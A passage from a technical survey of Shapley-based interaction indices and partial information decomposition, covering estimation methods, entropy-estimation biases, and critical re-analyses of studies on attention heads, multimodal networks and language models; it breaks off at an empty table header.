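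When the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, the masked version does not in general recover classical PID, even with two sources, though Aghilar and colleagues write that it does. If one input bit of a network that computes XOR perfectly is masked, the network assigns probability zero to the correct answer for half of the filled-in inputs. Its average log loss is therefore infinite, while the mutual information is at most 1 bit.

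## Computing the measures and the errors of estimation

Computing an interaction index exactly requires v(S) for every coalition, and 30 players have about a billion coalitions. Each value takes at least one run of the network, and many runs if the removal rule averages over replacements. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) evaluates every coalition only in games of up to 25 players. In larger games, researchers usually estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. The *shapiq* library includes exact scores for 2,042 benchmark games, so developers can measure the errors of their estimators.

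Information measures require few extra runs of the network, but the analyst has to estimate probabilities from a limited number of recorded values. The resulting errors often have a predictable sign and can be as large as the quantity being estimated.

### Sampling coalitions

The simplest estimator draws random orders of the players and averages the second differences at the coalitions that occur in them. It is slow because updating all the scores takes many runs. SHAP-IQ, a sampler by Fumagalli and colleagues, rearranges the index so that every coalition's value counts towards every score. For the Shapley interaction index (SII) of players 1 and 2 among three players, a coalition's value has weight +1/2 if the coalition contains both players or neither, and −1/2 if it contains only one.

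The analyst draws a coalition, runs the network, subtracts v(∅) from the output, multiplies the result by the coalition's weight, and divides by the probability of drawing that coalition. The estimate is the average over many draws. There are few very small and very large coalitions, so SHAP-IQ evaluates all of them if the budget allows.

SHAP-IQ gives unbiased estimates without assuming anything about sparsity or order, but the estimates can be noisy even when the players do not interact. Suppose each of three players adds 1 to the payoff. In the formula for players 1 and 2, the coalitions with positive weights contribute 1/2 + 1 + 3/2 = 3, and those with negative weights contribute −1/2 − 1/2 − 1 − 1 = −3. The total is zero, but a random sample of these terms rarely adds up to zero. The noise therefore depends on the size of the payoffs, even if the interaction is tiny.

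Thies and colleagues proved that, with n players, the variance of the estimate for a group of k players (k ≥ 2) is at most proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 players, this bound is 100 times as high for triples as for pairs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of SHAP-IQ at about 20 inputs.

### Weighted regression

Faith-Shap obtains its scores by fitting a formula to the coalition values. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends this approach to SII by solving one weighted least-squares problem for each interaction order. The empty and full coalitions get very large weights, so the fit is almost exact for those two. A simpler variant fits all orders in a single problem, but it does not converge to SII no matter how many coalitions the analyst samples.

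Regression makes better use of each run than SHAP-IQ and also assumes no sparsity. But it needs more coalitions than there are scores to fit, and 100 players have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Thies and colleagues consider the method accurate but too demanding for large games.

Interaction terms also help when the analyst only wants Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds selected interactions to the usual linear fit and then divides them among the players, which gives more accurate values than the linear fit alone.

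### Sparse Fourier recovery

A long text can have hundreds of words, so even a list of all the pairs is unwieldy. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX search for the few interactions that matter. They describe the value function with Fourier coefficients, which are easiest to see in the three two-player games from the beginning. Let s be −1 for a player who is present and +1 for one who is absent. Then the payoffs are

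gloves: 1/4 − s1/4 − s2/4 + s1·s2/4,

savings: 1/2 − s1/4 − s2/4,

keys: 3/4 − s1/4 − s2/4 − s1·s2/4.

The Fourier coefficient of a group is the number in front of its product. Here the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the second difference. Shapley values depend only on groups with an odd number of players. The single players have the same coefficients in all three games, so their Shapley values are also the same. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this dependence on odd groups to speed up estimation by fitting only those groups. An estimator of pair interactions cannot leave out the even groups, because it would discard the pair's own term.

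SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that those belong to small groups (up to about five players in the experiments). Kang and colleagues choose a set of masks, which are patterns of present and absent inputs, so that 256 sums of coefficients can be computed from the network's outputs. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.

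The next step finds which group each large coefficient belongs to. If the analyst switches some players between present and absent in every mask, a coefficient changes sign when its group contains an odd number of the switched players. The pattern of sign changes over several rounds of switching identifies the group. Switching one player at a time would take n rounds, but an error-correcting code from digital communication reduces this to about 5 log₂ n. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remainder. With three independent sets of masks, the whole procedure takes about 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n runs, or about 38,000 for 1,000 inputs.

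Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered coefficients predict the network's output on 10,000 new masks. On inputs of up to about 1,000 features, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score only single features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. It runs the network on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. On inputs of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs of language models roughly 15 to 25% better than a sparse linear model.

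The trees work well because the large coefficients are hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, so do most of the groups formed by removing one of its members. Butler and colleagues found this in more than 80% of cases on two tasks. But some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier description itself. For example, a payoff that is 1 when three players are all present and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three. The hierarchy helps the algorithm either way, but it is weak evidence that a language model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

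The accuracy tests can also miss errors in Shapley-based scores. The test masks hide each input with probability one half, so in a text of 512 words they nearly always hide between 220 and 292. SII, however, gives equal weight to every number of present words. A set of coefficients can therefore predict the test outputs well and still give poor SII scores if the network behaves differently when most words are present or most are absent.

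### Trees with a correction

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees, but it calculates the interaction indices directly from their leaves. Each leaf gives a prediction for all coalitions that include certain players and exclude certain others, and the indices of such a game have a closed formula. This takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whereas the conversion in ProxySPEX can take 4^d steps for a tree of depth d.

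The resulting scores describe the trees, which only approximate the network. ProxySHAP can correct for this by using a sampler like SHAP-IQ on the difference between the network and the trees. These differences are usually much smaller than the payoffs, so estimates based on them are less noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1). In larger games, it can add more error than it removes. For an image–text model with 60 to 72 players, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

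Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. The tests include games with more than 1,000 features. But exact scores for large games are available only for special cases, such as tree models, and a surrogate made of trees has an advantage on tree models. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP also did best on neural networks and synthetic games.

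### Tensor networks

A tensor network stores a large table as small, linked arrays. For 50 players, the table of coalition values has about 10^15 entries, but a chain of 50 arrays with links of width 16 has only about 25,600. The width limits how complicated the dependence between parts of the table can be. TN-SHAP, the method in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, relies on this limit instead of assuming that interactions are few or small.

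We first fit the tensor network to a sample of the model's outputs. In the fitted function, each player has a variable that ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). To compute the SII of players i and j, we set all the other variables to t and calculate the second difference of i and j. The result is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 2, so evaluating it at n − 1 values of t determines it. The SII is the polynomial's average between 0 and 1.

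If the fitted function is off by at most ε for every coalition, the error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pair and 2^k·ε for a group of k players. Interactions are often smaller than single effects, so the same fit can give accurate Shapley values but inaccurate interactions. On a medical dataset, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores (1 means the scores are proportional) fell from 0.994 for single features to 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for triples.

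KernelSHAP-IQ did about equally well for pairs in that comparison, at 0.633 after 1,000 evaluations. This is odd because the data have at most ten features, and therefore at most 1,024 coalitions, so an estimator that converges to SII should be close to the exact scores after that many evaluations. The estimator and the reference scores may have used slightly different value functions, in which case the comparison does not measure the accuracy of KernelSHAP-IQ.

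The largest test of TN-SHAP used synthetic functions of 100 inputs, ten of which mattered. TN-SHAP identified 76 to 98% of the important inputs, but the test did not cover interactions.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) adapted the method to molecules and other graphs by linking the arrays in the same pattern as the graph. On graphs of up to 20 nodes, the cosine similarity for pairs was 0.96 to 0.97. For triples, it was 0.48 when coalitions were sampled uniformly and 0.91 when the sample included coalitions that differ by a few neighboring nodes. In one timing test, an exact method designed for graphs produced a single explanation in 12 seconds, while TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds because of the time needed to fit the surrogate.

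| Method | Main assumption | Largest reported size | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | none | about 20 inputs, according to Kang and colleagues | unbiased, but noisy at higher orders |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | more sampled coalitions than scores | 50 inputs, in a timing test of TN-SHAP | similarity of 0.633 for pairs, in a doubtful comparison |
| SPEX | few large Fourier coefficients, small groups | about 1,000 inputs | up to 20% better than single-feature methods |
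| ProxySPEX | the same, and hierarchy | 512 words | 15 to 25% better than a sparse linear model |
| ProxySHAP | trees can approximate the game | more than 1,000 features | lowest error on 54 datasets |
| TN-SHAP | narrow links between arrays | 100 inputs, single features only | similarity of 0.637 for pairs on real data |

### Entropy from counts

The usual way to estimate entropy is to count how often each outcome occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. If we toss a fair coin twice, the estimate is 0 bits when the two results agree and 1 bit when they differ. Each case happens half of the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

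The same bias creates false mutual information. If we toss two independent coins twice, their estimated joint entropy averages 0.75 bits, because the two pairs of results differ three times in four. The estimated mutual information averages 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits instead of 0.

When every outcome occurs many times, the entropy estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of samples. Combining these errors for two sources and a target shows that interaction information is too high by about

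(K1 − 1)(K2 − 1)(KY − 1)/(2N).

For two neurons with ten levels each, ten classes and 10,000 examples, the error is 729/20,000 ≈ 0.036 nats, or about 0.05 bits of false synergy.

With very few samples, the error has the opposite sign. If a neuron has a different recorded value for every example, its value identifies the example and therefore the label. Two such neurons each appear to provide all of H(Y), and so does the pair. The estimated interaction information is H(Y) − H(Y) − H(Y) = −H(Y), which looks like complete redundancy. A simple check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the estimate. Any information estimated after shuffling is an error, because shuffled labels have no relation to the neurons.

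### Mutual information in deterministic networks

More data do not remove this problem from ordinary trained networks. After training, such a network usually contains no randomness, so the input X determines the activations T of each layer. With one-to-one activation functions such as tanh, distinct inputs almost always produce distinct activations, so T also determines X. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that I(X; T) is then infinite if X is continuous and constant if X is discrete.

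For a dataset of N distinct examples, each equally likely, the constant is log N. With 60,000 training images, every layer carries log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits about the input, both before and after training. Every layer also carries all the information about the label. Mutual information can't show which layer has made the label easier to read, because a difference in the last decimal place contributes as much to it as a large one.

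In an influential series of studies, Tishby and colleagues reported that the information in hidden layers changes during training. They divided each neuron's range into bins and calculated mutual information from the bin numbers. But the result depends on bin width. For a neuron whose activation is uniformly distributed, doubling the number of bins adds one bit of information about the input. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues conclude in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) that the binned results at best describe how activations cluster, a criticism they credit to Saxe and colleagues and to Goldfeld and colleagues.

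Two changes to the network can make the quantity meaningful. One is to add random noise to every neuron, which makes the true mutual information finite. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) shows that calculating it then reduces to estimating the entropy of a variable plus noise. The result depends on the noise level. For a normally distributed activation with variance 1, the mutual information is 3.3 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits when the standard deviation is 0.01.

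Ehrlich and colleagues instead train and run networks whose activations can take only a few values. Later layers receive these coarse values too, so they cannot use any detail that the analyst ignores. Information about the input therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next, whereas it can when the bins exist only in the analysis.

### Continuous and high-dimensional variables

Analysts who want to keep continuous values can avoid bins by using distances between samples. For each sample, the nearest-neighbor estimator of Kraskov and colleagues finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor when it compares both variables together. It then counts how many samples are closer than that in X alone (nx) and in Y alone (ny). Few such samples mean that X and Y are strongly dependent. The estimate in nats is

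ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(nx + 1) + ψ(ny + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. This method adapts to the density of the data, but it also has a ceiling. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, it cannot give more than 6.0 nats, even for two identical continuous variables, whose mutual information is infinite.

Ehrlich and colleagues later built on this estimator to calculate shared-exclusions redundancy for continuous variables. Their definition requires a density for "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2", and they use the sum of the two sources' densities. This sum depends on the units, so switching one source from centimeters to feet changes the redundancy. They recommend rescaling the sources first, which makes the choice of scale part of the definition.

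Gaussian estimators assume that all variables are jointly normal and use only their correlations. For two variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. These estimators need little data, but they miss relationships that don't show up in correlations. If two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product, as in XOR, every correlation is zero. A Gaussian estimator then gives 0 bits for each input and for the pair, missing one bit of synergy.

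Neural estimators train a second network to measure the dependence. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. MINE and InfoNCE give lower bounds on mutual information. InfoNCE trains a classifier to pick the true partner of x from N candidates, and the estimate is log N minus the classifier's loss. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log N.

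CLUB gives an upper bound by comparing the log-probability of y given x for true pairs and for random pairs. The bound can be loose. If y is a fair bit and x is a copy of it with a 10% chance of error, the true mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the bound is 1.27 bits, more than the 1-bit entropy of y. Bounds are particularly hard to use for interaction information, because the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

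### More than two sources

Most estimators of partial information decomposition (PID), including BROJA, handle only two sources. With six sources, the full lattice has more than 7.8 million parts. Data are also limited, since ten neurons with four possible values each have 1,048,576 joint states, many more than most datasets have images. For large layers, Ehrlich and colleagues analyze small samples of neurons or merge neurons into groups.

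*Shannon observables* (2025), which first appeared under the title *Shannon invariants*, avoids calculating the parts separately. The information that source i provides alone, I(Xi; Y), is the sum of all the parts available from that source. If we add these amounts for all sources, each part counts once for every single source that provides it. Dividing by the total information gives the average degree of redundancy,

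the sum over i of I(Xi; Y) / I(X1, …, Xn; Y).

The average degree of vulnerability uses the information lost when one source is missing,

the sum over i of I(Xi; Y | all the other sources) / I(X1, …, Xn; Y).

Three copies of a bit have an average redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0. The XOR of three bits has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 3, because losing any source destroys the information. Neither average depends on how redundancy is defined, and computing both for n sources requires only 2n + 1 mutual informations.

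But the averages contain only coalition values, so they cannot separate effects that cancel. Both averages are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 in the system with a shared bit and an XOR, and both are also 1 for the two-bit copy. The analyst still has to estimate the information that all the sources provide together, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from limited data.

### A worked case: the joint entropy of attention heads

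*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats attention heads, which distribute weight over the tokens of a text, as players and bases the payoff of a coalition on its joint entropy. Bouchaffra ran BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 arithmetic word problems. For each problem, he recorded the sequence of tokens to which a head gave the most weight, and counted how often each sequence occurred.

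In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215 nats. In the first layer of GPT-2, the values for pairs ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and one trio had a Möbius coefficient of −5.403. All the coefficients that Bouchaffra computed for trios were negative. Bouchaffra interprets these results as redundancy among the heads.

The main text uses the payoff v = H, which would reverse the sign of every reported coefficient. The reported signs match v = −H, which the derivation in the appendix gives before the text drops the minus sign. With that payoff, a negative value for a trio does indicate redundancy.

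The paper does not compare its values with the limit of the estimator, but the published numbers are enough for an independent check. A plug-in estimate from 500 examples cannot exceed ln 500 = 6.2146 nats, and it reaches this limit when all 500 recorded sequences are different. A sequence of token positions for a whole word problem will seldom occur twice. If both heads have 500 different sequences, so does the pair, and the estimated mutual information is

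6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215.

The paper reports this value for BERT and attributes slightly lower values, such as 6.204, to sampling noise. A head would have an entropy of about 6.204 if four pairs of examples each shared a sequence, since 6.2146 − 4 × (2/500) × ln 2 = 6.2035.

The GPT-2 values fit the same explanation. Bouchaffra notes that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. Call its entropy h, and suppose that heads 0 and 2, and every group of two or three heads, are at the limit L = ln 500. The mutual information of head 1 with either of the others is h + L − L = h. The trio's coefficient under v = −H is

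−(h + L + L − L − L − L + L) = −h.

Setting h = 5.403 gives the reported values of −5.403 for the trio, about 5.4 for each pair that includes head 1, and 6.2 for the pair of heads 0 and 2. About 222 equally common sequences would have an entropy of 5.403 nats.

The heads may be redundant, but we cannot tell from these estimates. Shuffling the 500 examples separately for each head would remove any relation between the heads. Yet the pair values would still be about 6.215 and the trio's coefficient about −5.403, as long as nearly all the combined sequences remained different. Detecting redundancy would require many more examples or a much coarser description of each head's attention.

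Bouchaffra also removed heads with low scores from GPT-2. A head's score is its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with each other head in its layer. If every pair is at the limit, the mutual information of heads i and j is H(Xi) + H(Xj) − L. With 12 heads in a layer, the score is then 6·H(Xi) plus a constant, so it ranks the heads by their own entropy and doesn't measure interactions. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. Low entropy may therefore be useful for choosing which heads to remove, even if the estimated interactions are an artifact.

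## Interactions between inputs in trained networks

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, applied a Shapley-based score, InterSHAP, and partial information decomposition (PID) to the same networks. InterSHAP treats modalities as players and measures the share of a network's behavior that comes from interactions between them. To compute it, they calculate the k-SII scores at order two for every example, average each score over the examples, take absolute values, and divide the total for pairs by the total for pairs and single modalities combined.

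For the comparison, the researchers built datasets of 20,000 examples. Each example had two vectors of about 100 numbers and a yes-or-no label. Depending on the dataset, the information about the label was in one vector only (unique), in the XOR of the two (synergistic), in both vectors (redundant) or in neither (random). They trained a small network on each dataset, and also scored the exact XOR rule where one existed.

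| Data | InterSHAP, exact rule | InterSHAP, network | PID synergy, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Synergistic | 99.7% | 98.0% | 0.39 |
| Redundant | none | 38.6% | 0.14 |
| Random | none | 57.8% | 0.48 |

Both measures are near zero for unique information and higher for the other three datasets. But PID assigns more synergy to the network trained on random labels than to the one that learned XOR. The PID estimates are also too low. A balanced XOR has 1 bit (0.69 nats) of synergy, but the estimate was 0.39 even for the exact rule.

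The values can be high on random data, even though the network could not predict the labels, because its output is still a function of both vectors and can combine them. Random labels have no synergy with the inputs apart from estimation error, so the value of 0.48 makes sense only if the target was the network's own prediction.

InterSHAP's percentage also doesn't show how large the effects are. On random data, the interaction added 0.18 on average to the probability of the predicted class, compared with 0.19 on redundant data and 0.45 on synergistic data. The percentage is higher for random than for redundant data because the network was less confident on random data. Its average probability there was 0.30 above the starting value of 0.5, compared with almost 0.49 on redundant data.

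With redundant data, a network can solve the task from either vector or from both, so there is no single correct score. This network gained 0.27 from the first vector, 0.03 from the second and 0.19 from their interaction. The interaction is positive, although two interchangeable inputs would often have a negative one, as the two keys do. InterSHAP's 38.6% therefore reflects the solution the network learned and does not show that the vectors contained the same information.

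### Averages and absolute values

Wenderoth and colleagues average interactions before taking absolute values, so interactions of opposite sign cancel. On balanced XOR, this could remove the whole effect. If the payoff is the probability of a fixed class, the second difference is +1/2 for examples in that class and −1/2 for the others, so the average is zero. More generally, if the modalities are independent and removal is marginal, v(S) averaged over all examples is the same for every coalition S, so every average score is zero whatever the network computes.

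The paper's plots show the probability of the predicted class instead. For XOR, this probability rises from 1/2 to 1 whichever answer is correct, so the second difference is always +1/2 and nothing cancels. Interactions can still cancel under this payoff if they raise the probability on some inputs and lower it on others.

A second version of InterSHAP calculates the percentage for each example and then averages the percentages. This avoids this cancellation, but it also stops errors from averaging out. The network trained on synergistic data scored 85.8% with this version and 98.0% with the first.

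### More than two modalities

InterSHAP fell from 98.0% with two synergistic modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their label is true when exactly one modality contains a 1, so two 1s determine the label without the other modalities, which reduces the synergy. Second, the networks learned the larger tasks less well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 94.4, 79.2 and 76.4 for two, three and four modalities.

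They could not rule out that the score itself contributed, and a calculation shows that it can. For the XOR of three fair bits, k-SII at order two gives each pair 1/4 and each bit −1/12. The absolute values sum to 3/4 for the pairs and 1/4 for the single bits, so InterSHAP is 75%, although no bit has any effect alone. With four bits it is 67%. Both scores are below 100% because InterSHAP counts the negative corrections as contributions of single modalities.

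This problem affects the "exactly one" rule less. With fair bits and marginal removal, a perfect classifier would score 92% for three modalities and 87.5% for four. The network scored 88.8% for three, which is close, but only 64.1% for four. Lower accuracy explains little of that gap, since the F1 score fell by less than three points between three and four modalities.

InterSHAP and PID synergy agree better on real data. Wenderoth and colleagues trained three networks to identify cell types from RNA and protein measurements, and four to predict diagnoses or mortality from hospital records. InterSHAP ranged from 0.4% to 12.3% and PID synergy from 0.06 to 0.11, and both ranked the seven networks in the same order, apart from ties in PID. Interactions can still be large for individual classes when the overall score is low. For the rarest cell type, with 97 of the 7,132 cells, the average probability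 exceeded its baseline by 0.52, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that difference.

### Properties of data and properties of models

The estimator in that comparison comes from Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*. They say that PID measures interactions present in the data before anyone trains a model, whereas Shapley values measure what a model has captured. This is true of PID when its target is the correct label, but they also use PID to describe a network by replacing the label with the network's prediction. Conversely, a Shapley-based index with mutual information as its payoff describes data. Either method can therefore describe data or a model, depending on the target chosen for PID or the payoff chosen for the Shapley-based index.

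Liang and colleagues use the BROJA definition and estimate it in two ways. One method sorts each variable into at most about 100 groups and solves for the least informative joint distribution. The other trains a neural network to find that distribution from small batches of examples. Both were exact on AND, OR and XOR. On a harder synthetic task with 0.56 bits of synergy and no redundancy, the estimates were only 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, with 0.07 and 0.11 bits of redundancy. The estimates were reliable enough to identify the main type of interaction, but not to measure its size.

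The results for familiar datasets are plausible. Synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes. In both, the answer depends on the question and the image together. Human judges rated 50 examples from each of six datasets, and for four of them the component they rated highest was also the largest in PID. For humor and sarcasm, the judges rated PID's largest component second, and they often disagreed on whether the words alone were enough.

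Liang and colleagues then analyzed the predictions of ten kinds of multimodal network. On average, the networks had 0.41 redundancy, 0.37 unique information and 0.21 synergy, which suggests that synergy is the hardest to learn. A model that adds separate predictions for each modality had a synergy of 0.09, compared with 0.33 for one that multiplies the modalities' features. The additive model's synergy need not be an error, since the sum of two coin flips also has synergy under mutual information.

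PID also helped to predict how much accuracy fell when a modality was missing. The loss had a correlation of 0.8 with that modality's unique information. Among cases with almost no unique information, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). This is expected, because synergistic information requires both modalities, while redundant information is available from either one.

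### Both scores in one training experiment

*InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports both kinds of score, on two of the same datasets: UR-FUNNY, which concerns humor in videos, and MAMI, which concerns hateful memes. To stop the network from relying on one dominant modality, the method hides random parts of each modality's features before the network combines them, and trains the network to produce consistent results from what remains.

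| Dataset and training | PID synergy, in nats | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY, without InfMasking | 0.0362 | 5.30% |
| UR-FUNNY, with InfMasking | 0.0469 | 9.25% |
| MAMI, without InfMasking | 0.0734 | 3.81% |
| MAMI, with InfMasking | 0.0868 | 6.73% |

The method increases both interaction scores, but they rank the datasets differently. MAMI has about twice as much PID synergy as UR-FUNNY but a lower InterSHAP score. The rankings can differ because Wen and colleagues calculated PID from the correct label and the features that each modality's encoder produces, so it measures the information available before the network combines the modalities. InterSHAP measures how the trained predictor's output depends on both modalities.

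The evidence for the increase is stronger for InterSHAP than for PID synergy. Over eight runs, the increase in InterSHAP was statistically significant on both datasets (p = 0.003 for each). PID synergy on MAMI rose by 0.013 nats, less than the variation of 0.016 nats between runs without InfMasking.

### Words and sounds

With more players, Shapley-based scores can show which parts of a single modality interact. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, scored pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in two language models. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the preceding ones, and BERT fills in a hidden token from the text on both sides. For each pair, they estimated a Shapley-Taylor score for every entry in the model's output and divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the vector for the complete sentence.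 A length is never negative, so the result shows how strongly two tokens interact, but not whether they reinforce each other or make each other unnecessary.

Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart or further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared pairs at equal distances to test whether tokens interact more when they are closer in the sentence's grammatical structure, measured by the number of links between them in a parse tree. For GPT-2, all the significant correlations were negative, as expected, but they ranged only from −0.05 to −0.09. For BERT, they ranged from −0.09 to +0.04. The paper describes the relation in GPT-2 as strong, but a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

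An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion about the two models, finding a strong relation with grammar in BERT but not in GPT-2. A change in sentence length may partly explain the difference, since the earlier version cut sentences off after 50 tokens and the later one after 20. The claim that one type of model relies more on grammar needs better evidence.

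The result for idioms is more convincing. In the 2025 version, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs the same distance apart, and this held in both models. The effect was larger for expressions such as "close call", whose meaning does not follow from the separate words, than for ones such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meaning. Since the words in both kinds often occur together, co-occurrence alone does not explain the difference.

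Singhvi and colleagues also studied wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on 960 hours of English. The players were short, consecutive slices of sound. Slices interacted more around a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than around one between two consonants. This is consistent with phonetics, since neighboring consonants change how a vowel sounds and a listener needs them to identify it. Consonants that speakers pronounce with a more open mouth, which makes them more like vowels, also tended to interact more. Both versions of the study report these results.

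### Do networks use only a few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's research group makes the much broader claim that a well-trained network usually has only a few large Möbius coefficients for a given input, and that these are symbolic patterns of inference (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*). In a network that recognizes three-dimensional shapes, for example, the coefficient for a motorbike's light and front wheel together was usually positive. The researchers use the log odds of the correct answer as the payoff, replace absent inputs with a fixed baseline, and call a coefficient salient if it is at least 5% as large as the largest one.

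Their theorem has three conditions for an input with n players:

- Coefficients for groups of more than M players are zero.
- The average payoff of coalitions of a given size, measured from the empty coalition, does not fall as the size increases.
- That average does not fall too quickly as players are removed. For coalitions of m′ players, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average for m players, where m′ is at most m and p is a positive constant.

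Under these conditions, the number of salient coefficients for groups of k players is at most on the order of

n^(p+δ) / (τ|η|).

Here τ is the threshold for a salient coefficient, δ is a correction to the exponent, and η is the share of the group-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The proof bounds the sum of the coefficients and uses it to limit how many can be large. If many large coefficients cancel, their sum can be small even though there are many of them, so the bound on their number becomes weak.

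Ren and colleagues tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on 1,000 sentences. They chose ten words from each sentence as players, which gives 1,024 coalitions per sentence. The average p was between 1.11 and 1.18, and the second condition held for 85 to 90% of the sentences.

| Model | Salient coefficients, average | Theoretical bound, average |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
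| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |

Only 3 to 5% of the coefficients were salient, which is impressive sparsity. The theorem explains much less of it, because the bound allows 18 to 29% of all coefficients to be large, and sentences that failed the second condition were also sparse, with averages of 43 to 80 salient coefficients.

The first condition is also weak in this test. Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which, with ten players, excludes only the coefficient for all ten. Suppose the payoff is 1 if any of nine particular words is present and 0 otherwise, so the tenth word has no effect. This payoff meets all three conditions with p = 1, but its expansion has 511 nonzero coefficients, all +1 or −1. The theorem still holds because δ can be large, but it does not guarantee what we would call a sparse expansion here. The evidence that real models have few salient coefficients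 is therefore mainly experimental.

Ren and colleagues list several cases where sparsity fails, including large OR relations, random noise, periodic functions, and tasks such as judging whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s. They suggest treating an OR relation as a single concept, for example when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognize the sky. This keeps the explanation short, but sparsity then depends on which relations the analyst allows as basic units.

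That choice causes a further problem, which the same group described in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). To include OR relations, the analyst splits the network's output into two parts and expands one in AND terms and the other in OR terms. The output can be split in many ways. The two keys, for example, can be written as one OR term or as three AND terms, and both descriptions give the correct value for every coalition.

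Chen and colleagues found that choosing the split with the smallest total size of coefficients doesn't give a unique answer either. They ran the search twice on the same BERT model and the same sentences, with different starting values, and kept the 100 largest interactions of each type. Only 21% of these interactions appeared in both runs. Because the network hadn't changed, this is strong evidence against reading such a list as the set of patterns the network uses.

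Their remedy was to search for interactions that several networks share when trained on the same task, which made the extracted interactions more similar across networks. But agreement between networks doesn't measure how accurately the interactions describe any one network. An analyst looking for the cause of an error, for instance, may want to find an unusual interaction in a single network.

Outside this group, the 2025 ProxySPEX results support the idea that language models respond to fairly few interactions, even in long texts. However, ProxySPEX counts Fourier coefficients, and a function that is sparse in one description can be dense in another.

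### Images and questions

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies PID to 26 models with between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters. The players are the image and the text of a multiple-choice question. The target is the model's distribution over the possible answers, so PID describes the model and does not use the correct answers.

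PID requires the answer distribution given the image alone and given the text alone, but these models normally receive both. Xiu and colleagues replaced the internal codes of one modality with random noise that had the same average and spread, then ran the model again. The information measure therefore depends on how an input is removed, as Shapley-based measures do. The text-only distribution should be the average of the model's answer distributions over all the images that might accompany that text. The noise may not produce that average, so the image-only, text-only and combined distributions may not be consistent with a single joint distribution.

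Redundancy and the image's unique information were small throughout, so the main components were synergy and the text's unique information. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
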